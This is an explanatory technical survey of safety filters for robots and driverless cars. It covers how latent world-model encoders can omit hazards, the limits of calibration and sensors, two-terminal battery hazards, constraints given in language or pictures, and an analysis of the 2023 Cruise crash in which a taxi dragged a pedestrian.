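A latent filter judges an action from the numbers its encoder computes, so it cannot react to anything the encoder leaves out. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measured the consequences in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal, and in each episode a block sits in one of the maze's seven open squares. The planner uses a world model whose encoder receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. The block is visible in the images, but the latent contains almost no information about its position.

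Each action consists of five pushes, and the filter either approves all five or makes the ball brake. The researchers call an action a *hazard* if the ball hits the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards. They labelled 3,000 episodes of random actions this way, and about one action in six was a hazard. The labels come from the simulator's physics, so they are close to objective safety. However, the researchers treat braking as the only escape, so an action counts as a hazard even if the ball could still avoid a collision by steering.

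### One latent, one verdict

The filter's only inputs are the latent and the proposed action, so if two states have the same latent, the filter must classify any given action the same way in both. If the action is safe in one state and hazardous in the other, the filter misclassifies it in one of them, however well it was trained.

A test of this used 600 *scene pairs*. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block is in a different square, so the action is hazardous in only one. In the planner's latent space, the two scenes of a pair were typically about 80,000 times closer together than scenes from different pairs. The filter rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. That makes 484 false alarms and 116 misses, so half of its 1,200 decisions were wrong.

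Information can get lost when the sensors turn the state into an observation or when the encoder turns the observation into a latent. If two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent, and the robot needs another sensor or a longer history to tell them apart. If the observations differ but the latents are the same, a different encoder can recover the difference. In the maze, the images show the block, so the encoder discarded it.

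A filter that compares predicted latents with observed ones, like that of Cao and Bansal, may not detect such an omission. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that a world model can predict every latent perfectly while the robot becomes less and less safe. In one of their examples, a cart balances a pole while moving along a track that extends 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it changes. The pole moves in the same way wherever the cart is, so a model can predict this latent exactly. In two simulated runs, the latents were identical throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9 seconds. A monitor that receives only the latents and commands could not distinguish these runs.

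A filter can sometimes allow for missing information by keeping a margin. The margin has to cover the *fiber defect*, which is how much less safe the robot could be than a reference state with the same latent. The defect is finite if, for example, the hidden quantity settles down by itself. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of small encoders for the cart, and trained one encoder in each pair with an extra term that rewarded keeping the cart's position. This reduced the typical estimated defect from the equivalent of 1.6 m of track to 6 cm. The error in the predicted latents could not be used to tell which encoders were better, and was slightly larger on average for those that kept the position.

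### Why the encoder dropped the block

The maze's world model follows a design from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026). It is trained to predict the next latent and to infer, from the first and last latents of a sequence, which actions the robot took in between.

An encoder trained only to predict can succeed by discarding whatever is hard to predict, even if it matters. Toso and colleagues prove that an encoder can discard every unstable part of a system's motion and still reach the lowest possible training loss, even with a standard safeguard against uninformative latents. The second goal counteracts this by making the encoder keep whatever the actions can change.

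The ball cannot move the block, so encoding the block's position does not directly help meet the second goal. The encoder also receives the ball's position and velocity separately, so it may be able to meet both goals using little information from the images. This probably explains the omission. An earlier paper, *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), describes roughly the reverse case, in which models of the same family failed to track a moving dot when the background noise was fixed.

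### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

In recorded data, almost no two latents are exactly equal, so Mootz, Amani and Akhavian group similar latents and similar actions into *cells*. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose the data contain 100 safe actions and 10 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
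| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 6 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards and 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard must refuse all three cells, including their 50 safe actions. Refusing cell A as well would only add false alarms, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse. The same argument works for any counts.

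A single hazard rules out a whole cell. If the filter were allowed to miss one hazard in ten, it could accept cell B and refuse only 25% of the safe actions.

The overlap also depends on cell size. If every action had a cell to itself, the overlap would be zero. The researchers divided 96,000 training actions among 900 cells, so each cell holds about 107 on average, 18 of them hazards. Almost every cell will therefore contain a hazard unless the latent separates safe situations from dangerous ones.

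### Three ways to use the safety labels

The researchers compared three designs. In the first, they trained the world model without safety labels, then trained a small classifier to recognise hazards from the planner's latent. In the second, they added the labels to the world model's own training to encourage its encoder to keep safety-relevant information. In the third, they left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder on the labels, with a latent of 20 numbers instead of 192.

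Conformal calibration then set each filter's threshold from held-out hazards, so that the chance of accepting a new hazard was at most 2%.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
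| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The filters blocked far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggested, because a trained classifier can give different outputs within a cell. The separate encoder still had the lowest overlap when the researchers halved or doubled the number of latent groups.

The lower refusal rate is at most partly due to the block. When the researchers gave the same kind of classifier the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, even though it had all the relevant information. The separate encoder seems to have put the information in a form the classifier could use more easily. The scene pairs are better evidence about the block's effect, because the two scenes in each pair differ only in the block.

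Adding the safety labels to the world model's training made little difference. But the researchers trained this version only once, with one label weighting, so a heavier weighting might have worked better.

### A 2% average that hides the block

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as expected from their calibration. But the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of *block hazards*, which are hazards that would have been safe without the block.

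The two figures are compatible if block hazards are rare. If block hazards make up a tenth of all hazards, a filter that accepts 15% of them and 0.5% of the others accepts about 2% overall. If the robot later works somewhere more cluttered, where half of all hazards involve a block, the same filter will accept about 8%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a guarantee that holds on average still permits systematic failure in one group if results in other groups make up for it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that no useful method can guarantee a given accuracy in every sizeable group without further assumptions.

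Engineers can calibrate separately on a group of hazards, but only if they know to single it out. With at least 49 held-out block hazards, they could set a threshold that limits misses of block hazards to 2%. The filter on the planner's latent would then have to refuse many more safe actions, because the latent still would not encode the block's position.

### The filters in use

The researchers then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them. The second column gives the share of those 109 in which the ball reached the goal, and the last two columns give the share of all 150 episodes that ended in a collision.

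| Filter | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. It still collided in about 7% of episodes, more often than with either of the other two latent filters. Those filters left the ball short of a reachable goal in more than 60% of episodes, and it had little chance of hitting anything when it hardly moved.

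The 2% limit does not apply to this test, because the researchers calibrated the filters on random actions and a planner chooses its actions differently. The results also come from one simulated maze and one world model, so they do not show how often encoders omit obstacles in general.

Evidence from other simulations supports letting safety labels shape the encoder. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared six image encoders on three tasks, including a humanoid robot putting an apple in a bowl. When they adjusted the encoder while training the filter, violations fell in 16 of the 18 cases. In a driving task, however, the vehicle reached fewer goals with five of the six adjusted filters. Tabbara and colleagues also found that an encoder with a strong record in robot control was not consistently among the best for safety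 filtering.

### Dangers that a camera cannot show

A better encoder cannot help if the observation lacks the necessary information. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, studied this problem using temperature, which an ordinary colour camera does not measure. In their simulation, a vehicle on a hot plate burns if it stays too long, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle has left the plate. A filter trained on these images learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it burned without the damage ever appearing in an image. A filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle off in time.

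Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reveals about the safety label Y with the ratio

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the *entropy* of the label, or the uncertainty about it before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if the image reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. Since H(Y | X) is hard to compute, the researchers train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and use its average prediction loss instead. This loss is never smaller than H(Y | X), so the estimated ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio.

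For example, if 20% of situations are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.72 bits, and a classifier with an average loss of 0.60 bits would give a ratio of 0.17. In the vehicle simulation, the ratio was 0.18 for colour images and 0.91 for infrared. Classification accuracy was 86% for colour and 98% for infrared. The 86% makes the colour images look more useful than they are, because always predicting the more common label also gives high accuracy.

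In a test, a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials with a colour camera alone, and in all 20 when an infrared camera was added.

The researchers' remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives colour images but has to predict both the colour and the infrared images. Using only the colour camera, the resulting filter also lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan keeps the wax from overheating, but the filter's timing was still imprecise. On a scale where the wax counted as overheated above 0.75, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.07 for the filter with both cameras. The information ratio for the new encoder was still only 0.15, because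 training cannot add a temperature reading to a colour image.

In another experiment, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera could show spilled rice but not whether the bottle held any, so the world model could recognise a spill but not reliably predict one. The researchers calibrated two filters on 50 spills, aiming to let through 12% of the movements that cause a spill. The second filter also used a touch sensor. The table shows how often each filter allowed the pouring movement in 50 trials per bottle.

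| Sensors | Filled bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The camera-only filter treated the two bottles almost alike, as expected if it could not tell them apart. Calibration kept its miss rate close to the target, but the filter blocked 82% of the harmless movements.

### Finding out which part is at fault

A low information ratio does not show whether the sensor or the encoder is responsible, because the classifier uses the encoder's output. In the maze, for example, the planner's latent would presumably have a low ratio for block hazards, even though the images show the block.

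Engineers can investigate the omission by training a new encoder on the same observations and the safety labels. If the new encoder separates safe from unsafe cases, the old one had discarded the information. If it can't, the sensor may be inadequate, or there may have been too little training data.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli offer a more rigorous test in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022). They calculate an upper limit on how well any controller, whatever its design, training or computing power, could perform a task with a given sensor. If that limit is too low, the robot needs a different sensor. The calculation requires a probabilistic model of the sensor and of how the robot and its surroundings behave. Such a model would be hard to write down for a pan of melting wax.

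## A battery-recycling robot and hazards missing from the specification

The maze filter lacked the information to apply a correct definition of failure. A filter can also have the wrong definition, even when its information is exact. In battery recycling, for example, a metal object near one terminal of a charged cell may be harmless, but it short-circuits the cell if it bridges both terminals.

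*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* studies this hazard in simulation. A robot arm carries a grocery item, which stands in for the conductor, past a battery module with two exposed terminals. The arm's task policy is OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that the researchers left unchanged. The simulation does not include electricity, so the researchers count a hazard whenever the item comes within 20 mm of both terminals at once.

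### Two zones or one joint condition

Let d₁ and d₂ be the object's distances from the two terminals. A conventional filter puts a keep-out zone of width ρ around each terminal, so it rejects a movement if

d₁ ≤ ρ or d₂ ≤ ρ

A short circuit requires the object to be near both, so the joint condition is

d₁ ≤ ρ and d₂ ≤ ρ

Suppose each zone extends 10 mm from its terminal. An object 12 mm from both terminals is a hazard but falls outside both zones. The filter would also reject an object 8 mm from one terminal and 60 mm from the other, which is harmless. Zones of 20 mm would cover every hazardous position but cause more false alarms. The researchers checked the arm's unfiltered movements and found that 20 mm zones would have rejected 10.9% of its actions, compared with 0.2% for the joint condition. At 40 mm, the figures were 41.9% and 3.7%.

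To apply the joint condition, the filter predicts the object's position over the next three control steps, assuming its orientation stays the same. It rejects the command if the larger of the two distances falls to ρ or below at any step. A third version also requires a smaller minimum distance from each terminal separately.

### What the filters prevented

In the main test, the terminals were 50 mm apart and at the height where the arm carries objects. Without a filter, hazards occurred in 26.9% of runs, and the arm completed its task in 44.8%. When the terminals were at bench height, the arm had passed well above them and the hazard never arose.

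The joint condition did worse at first. With a 5 mm margin, hazards occurred in 31.2% of runs, compared with 8.0% for separate zones of the same width. An object 36 mm wide, held midway between the terminals, leaves a 7 mm gap on each side, so a 5 mm margin is too small to detect it. The separate zones can't detect it there either, but they often stop the object earlier, as it passes the first terminal.

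After the researchers tuned each margin, the difference disappeared. Zones of 10 mm and a joint margin of 20 mm both reduced hazards to 1.6%, with similar task success, and the third version did about as well. The arm only had to carry objects past the battery, so it rarely needed to be close to a single terminal. The joint condition might be more useful for a robot that has to unscrew a terminal.

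The fallback mattered more than the choice of condition. The table shows the share of runs in which the arm completed its task and the share with a hazard.

| Fallback | Joint condition, completed | Joint condition, hazard | Separate zones, completed | Separate zones, hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop moving | 14.6% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Small correction by barrier condition | 46.9% | 14.1% | 45.3% | 15.6% |
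| First acceptable command from a list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 51.6% | 35.9% |

When the fallback was to stop, the filter intervened in about 20% of control steps, compared with 2% for retreating, presumably because the policy kept repeating the rejected command. The last two fallbacks stay close to the policy's command, which is usually considered desirable in a safety filter, but here it kept the object near the boundary, where further movement could easily create a hazard. With 10 mm zones, an object can stay outside both zones and still be within 20 mm of both terminals. Retreating takes the arm further from its intended path, which can disrupt a learned policy, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* warns, but it hardly reduced task success in this test.

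These results assume the filter has the exact geometry. When the researchers added random errors of typically 10 mm to the object's estimated size, hazards with the separate zones rose from 1.6% to 12.0%. Errors of typically 20 mm in the terminals' positions raised them only to 9.4%. If the size estimate is too small, both distance estimates are too large, whereas independent position errors may partly cancel out.

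### An accurate check of the wrong condition

The researchers also tried a monitor that intervened on contact. Like the other filters, it used exact state information. It stopped 9.7% of the arm's actions, but the hazard rate did not change. Two thirds of the hazards had occurred without the object touching anything. With the monitor, the arm failed 17 tasks that it had completed without it, and completed only two that it had failed.

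This monitor's failure set contained contacts, but the hazard was proximity to both terminals, so better sensors or a better model of the arm would not have helped. A filter with an exact model and an exact safe set can still permit harm if its failure set omits the hazard.

The 20 mm criterion only approximates a short circuit. When the researchers rescored one set of runs at 50 mm, the ranking of the two conditions reversed, with hazards in 54.7% of runs for the joint condition and 43.8% for separate zones. At 50 mm, a tiny object midway between the terminals would count as a hazard even though it doesn't connect them. The filter also assumes that the object conducts electricity and the cell is charged, so every intervention would be a false alarm if the arm were carrying a plastic cap.

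The same problem arises in navigation. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that only avoided obstacles. In 30 simulated runs, the robot's controller tried to do something inappropriate, such as drive between traffic cones that marked a closed area. The filter enforced its rules without error but prevented none of these violations.

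The researchers then had a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, infer rules from the robot's camera images. With these rules, the filter succeeded in 93.3% of the same runs. It again never failed to enforce its rules, so the errors came from the rules themselves or from where the system placed them on the map. Sometimes the model recognised a hazard too late for the robot to avoid it. The model needed about four seconds per image.

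Some hazards are not visible. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that is interrupted while rinsing paint out of a dark cloth and later has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not it still contains paint, so the rule has to depend on whether the robot finished cleaning it.

### Naming a constraint in words

If engineers cannot list every hazard in advance, people near the robot could add some while it operates. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this with a wheeled robot. The robot starts with a map of physical obstacles and a safety value function V computed from that map.

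A person then says, for example, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". The vision-language model OWLv2 draws a rectangle around the part of the camera image that matches the description. The robot uses the camera's depth measurements to project the rectangle onto its floor map, and adds this area to the failure set. The computer then updates V. Starting from the old V makes this faster, because a new forbidden area usually affects only some states.

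In two simulated homes and on a real robot, this method avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas the person had named. In the caution tape test, the real robot took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 seconds for a planner that drove through the taped-off area. Another planner, which received the same instruction but had no filter, steered around the tape but hit a physical obstacle. These tests show that the method can work, but they are too few to establish a failure rate.

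The wording of the command changed the size of the forbidden area. In a simulated home gym, telling the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the true size, which left at least 17% of the gym area unprotected. "Exercise station" produced an area 4.04 times the true size, which included most of the room. An area of the right size can still be in the wrong place. If the forbidden area and the true area are each 10 m² but overlap by only 5 m², half of the true area is unprotected and the robot needlessly avoids 5 m² elsewhere.

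A new constraint may also come too late for the robot to obey. In one test, updating V took three seconds, during which a robot at the simulation's top speed of 1 m/s would travel 3 m with an outdated safe set. When the command came late, the robot could not avoid the gym area completely, so the filter steered it out as fast as possible. If the robot from the earlier examples is moving at 2 m/s when someone forbids a rug 0.8 m ahead, it will end up on the rug however quickly the filter updates, because it needs 1 m to stop.

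In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) retested this approach with a different filter. In 20 simulated runs with forbidden areas, the robot respected the constraint in 70% but ran out of time in 45% because the forbidden area was too large. Their own system, which traces the outline of each object instead of drawing a rectangle, respected the constraint in every run and timed out because of oversized areas in only 5%.

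Feng and colleagues also allow constraints that involve speed as well as distance. A language model converts each instruction into a form with fields for the object, distance and speed limits. For an instruction such as "be extra careful near stairs", the robot fails only if it is both too close to the stairs and moving too fast. The safety margin is therefore the larger of the distance margin and the speed margin, just as the two-terminal filter uses the larger of two distances. In 60 attempts, the language model produced the correct constraint 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight.

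Santos and colleagues' method can only add areas, so it could not express the two-terminal condition. A rectangle around the battery would prevent the short circuit but also block useful work. In the battery study, the arm completed 37.0% of its tasks with a single box covering the gap between the terminals and 60.4% with the two-terminal condition, at similar hazard rates.

An alternative is to ask a vision-language model directly whether an image violates a rule. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested eleven models on 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 56.4% of the images with a violation and 95.2% of those without. Two models detected no violations.

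The researchers therefore used exact distances from the simulator to train their own filter, which receives camera images and a written constraint. When the task policy drove the arm towards an object, the arm hit the object in 26% of runs if the constraint named it and in 74% if the constraint did not. For objects absent from the filter's training, the rates were 52% when named and 60% when not, so naming the object made little difference. In another test, the instruction named a coloured cube, but the object of that colour was a cylinder. The filter guided the arm to the cylinder in 64% of runs, which a user may or may not want.

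### Showing a picture of what to avoid

A user may find it easier to show the robot an unwanted outcome than to describe it. *AnySafe* extends the latent safety filter so that it avoids situations resembling a picture supplied during operation. The filter encodes the current camera image and the user's picture as latents z and c. A small network called a *projector* then converts both into vectors p(z) and p(c), and the safety margin is

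ℓ(z; c) = −similarity of p(z) and p(c)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction. A situation counts as a failure if ℓ is at or below a threshold δ. For example, with δ = −0.7, a similarity of 0.8 gives ℓ = −0.8, so the situation is a failure.

The researchers set δ by labeling pairs of images that should count as similar and applying conformal calibration. They then train V and the fallback policy as for the original latent filter, but use randomly chosen training images as the ones to avoid. When the robot is running, δ is also the threshold for V. Changing δ does not require retraining, because subtracting a constant from every margin lowers V by the same constant. The calibration covers only the similarity measure, so errors in V can still cause the filter to miss hazards.

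The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car with 50 different pictures. It passed 8.2% of unsafe states and rejected 3.4% of safe ones. A latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle passed 4.1% of unsafe states. The researchers could also adjust the size of the forbidden area by changing the filter's threshold. With thresholds calibrated for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively.

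A robot arm swept chocolates with a brush on a real table while the filter kept them away from the place shown in a picture. In 30 replayed sweeps, the chocolates were within the forbidden distance of that place less than 2% of the time. The filter also detected a forbidden place between two others, which three separately trained filters all missed.

A user's photograph of chocolates in a corner also shows the arm, the brush and the lighting, and the filter has to determine which of these the user meant. Without the projector, the car's filter let through 48% of unsafe states, because similarity between the raw latents did not correspond well to distance. For the sweeping task, the researchers trained the projector on the positions of objects in 300 labelled recordings, so a filter shown a broken cup would probably try to keep objects away from that spot rather than prevent breakages. The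 researchers limit their claims to pictures like those in the world model's training data.

The projector discards information that does not help define the failure, but the filter may need that information to predict the failure. When V and the fallback received only the projected vectors, the fallback kept the car safe for 50.4% of safe starting states, compared with 92.4% under the full design. The projected vectors retained the car's position but lost its heading.

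One picture can also fit several rules. A photograph of a metal bar across two battery terminals could mean that the bar must stay away from each terminal, or only that it must not be near both at once. A second picture, showing the bar at one terminal and labelled harmless, would rule out the first reading, but *AnySafe* does not accept harmless examples during operation.

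## A driverless car that moved after hitting a pedestrian

The battery-recycling tests showed that the choice of fallback can matter more than the condition that triggers it. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over to get out of traffic. The pedestrian was under the car, and this fallback injured her by dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

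The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, with confidential details redacted. The published text does not identify a particular filter algorithm in the car, but the car's collision response had the same parts as a safety filter: software that detected collisions, a rule that selected a response, and a set of stopping manoeuvres.

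### The collision

The Cruise car was driving beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver then fled.

The table gives Exponent's timings, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

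| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
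| 1.78 s | The car comes to its first stop | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again and drags her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop | 0 mph |

These figures are consistent. Covering 21.5 feet in 0.78 seconds requires an average of 18.8 mph, which is within the range of recorded speeds. The second movement covered about 20 feet in 7 seconds, an average of 2 mph, so the car can only have reached 7.7 mph briefly.

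According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car "braked aggressively" but still hit the pedestrian. The timeline shows that it slowed by only 0.5 mph before the impact. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that hard braking began afterwards.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started to brake at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the software would have had to respond instantly or anticipate the danger. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the car's last chance to brake in time. A human driver would probably have hit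 her too. Exponent estimates that people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would then have needed over a second to stop.

Before the impact, the cautious choice would have been to intervene earlier. The Cruise car's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. While the pedestrian was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

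### Why the car moved again

After detecting the impact, the software used tracking data from just before the collision to work out which part of the car had hit something. By then, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distances with lasers, could detect little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

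A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For the supposed side impact, the software selected a less severe response, an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's digital map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop.

If either the impact location or the map had been right, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. It took both errors together to cause the harm, whereas the two errors in the earlier example of the robot with a faulty distance sensor and underestimated brakes cancelled each other out.

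According to Exponent, the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian as a person did not contribute to its choice of manoeuvre. When responding to a collision, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian. The crucial perception error was about where she was. One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not track them. As with the block in the maze, the system failed to use information that was in the images.

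The car stopped the second time because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. The software still had not recognised that someone was trapped. Koopman writes that without this second stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that this fault mode slows the car gradually. The timings support him. The car took three seconds to stop, but it would have needed only 0.8 seconds from 7.7 mph at the average deceleration of its first stop.

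### The recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It accused the company of failing to disclose the car's second movement at their first meeting. Cruise paused its driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also investigated whether Cruise's cars were taking enough care around pedestrians.

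On 7 November, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said the defect could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. The company installed a software update first in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before restarting that service.

Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still in the October collision. That addresses the known failure but does not show how the new software would handle other collisions, including those after which a car should move.

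### When an intervention makes a safe state unsafe

When the car first stopped, it had already hit the pedestrian, but it could still avoid dragging her by staying where it was. If failure is defined as dragging her, the car was objectively safe at that point. The software judged that the car should leave the traffic lane, and this intervention moved it from a safe state into the failure set.

This case shows that intervening earlier or more often is not always cautious, though people often claim it is. It is cautious if the fallback is safe wherever the filter might use it, because a false alarm then only wastes time or reduces performance. The robot approaching a wall can safely brake too early as long as nothing is behind it. But a proof that a fallback works from one state does not guarantee safety if the robot is actually in another.

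Even braking can be the wrong response. Suppose a second robot follows half a metre behind the first, both moving at 2 m/s. The first brakes needlessly at 2 m/s², and the second takes half a second to react before braking equally hard. The second robot hits the first while moving 1 m/s faster. If the first robot was still far from the wall, it could have avoided the collision by driving on.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles with older versions of the company's driving software. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, the defect was unexpected braking, which could increase the risk that a vehicle following closely would hit the car from behind.

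Engineers therefore have to count the harm that a filter's interventions cause as well as the harm they prevent. Suppose a more sensitive filter would prevent one more crash a year but cause 50 more false alarms. If one false alarm in 40 leads to an equally serious crash, the change would cause 1.25 crashes a year to prevent one. Whether the filter should be more sensitive depends on how dangerous its fallback is in ordinary traffic.

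The "do no harm" rule for the F-16 keeps Auto GCAS from acting on faulty navigation data, which leaves the pilot in control. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so if its software keeps it from pulling over, it may remain stopped in a dangerous place.

### What "minimal risk condition" means

Cruise designed the pull-over manoeuvre to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, a document that sets out the vocabulary of driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman stresses that the risk in this condition need not be objectively minimal. A car can meet the definition while stopped where another vehicle may hit it.

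There can also be several such conditions for one car. When a Cruise car detected a serious malfunction, its response depended on how well it could still drive:

| Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|
| Reduced performance, but able to pull over | Stop at a safe place beside the road |
| Main driving system partly lost | Slow down gradually and steer clear of high-risk places such as intersections |
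| Main driving system completely lost | Stop quickly in the current lane |

This scheme makes sense if the main problem is a broken component. A car that can still steer reliably should usually be able to find a better place to stop than the middle of the road. But Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the October crash. The car was fully able to drive, but it had the wrong information about where the pedestrian was.

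Koopman therefore argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance, even if the car holds up traffic. The Cruise car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over, and it was already moving when Cruise's remote staff connected to it, within five seconds of the impact.

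One remote operator reported seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, so waiting a few seconds would probably have given the car better information than it had. However, a remote operator could make mistakes too, and the connection could fail.

### When staying put is dangerous

Pulling over has a safety purpose, because a car stopped in the road can cause another collision or obstruct emergency vehicles. Cruise's cars had already been criticized for blocking streets and interfering with emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

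Fortune (2025) reported that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing and disrupted traffic. Traffic lights were out at major intersections, and The Drive described Waymos stopped at intersections. Stopping may be reasonable for one car that cannot interpret a junction, but many cars stopping at once can block routes that other vehicles need.

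Waiting can be much worse on a railway crossing. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks at a crossing in San Diego. It reversed through a lowered gate to clear the tracks, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. This damaged the gate, but there were no reports of a train hitting the car. A filter that never allowed driving through lowered gates would have kept the car on the tracks. It would have been best not to stop there, but once the car was on the tracks, damaging the gate was the lesser harm.

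The choice depends on q, the probability that moving the car will injure someone underneath it, and p, the probability that waiting will lead to another crash. If the two outcomes are equally harmful, the car should move only if q is smaller than p. If q is 1%, the car should wait on a quiet street, where the risk from waiting half a minute might be 0.1%. It should move if it is on a railway crossing with a train about to arrive, where p might be 90%, even though the evidence about a person underneath is the same.

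Waiting may also provide information that changes q. If a remote operator can check the cameras within five seconds, the car can compare the risk of waiting that long with the benefit of knowing whether someone is trapped. This comparison fails if the software is confidently wrong, as Cruise's was about the side impact. The estimate of q must therefore allow for errors in the car's tracking, especially just after a collision, when a person may be too close for some sensors to detect.

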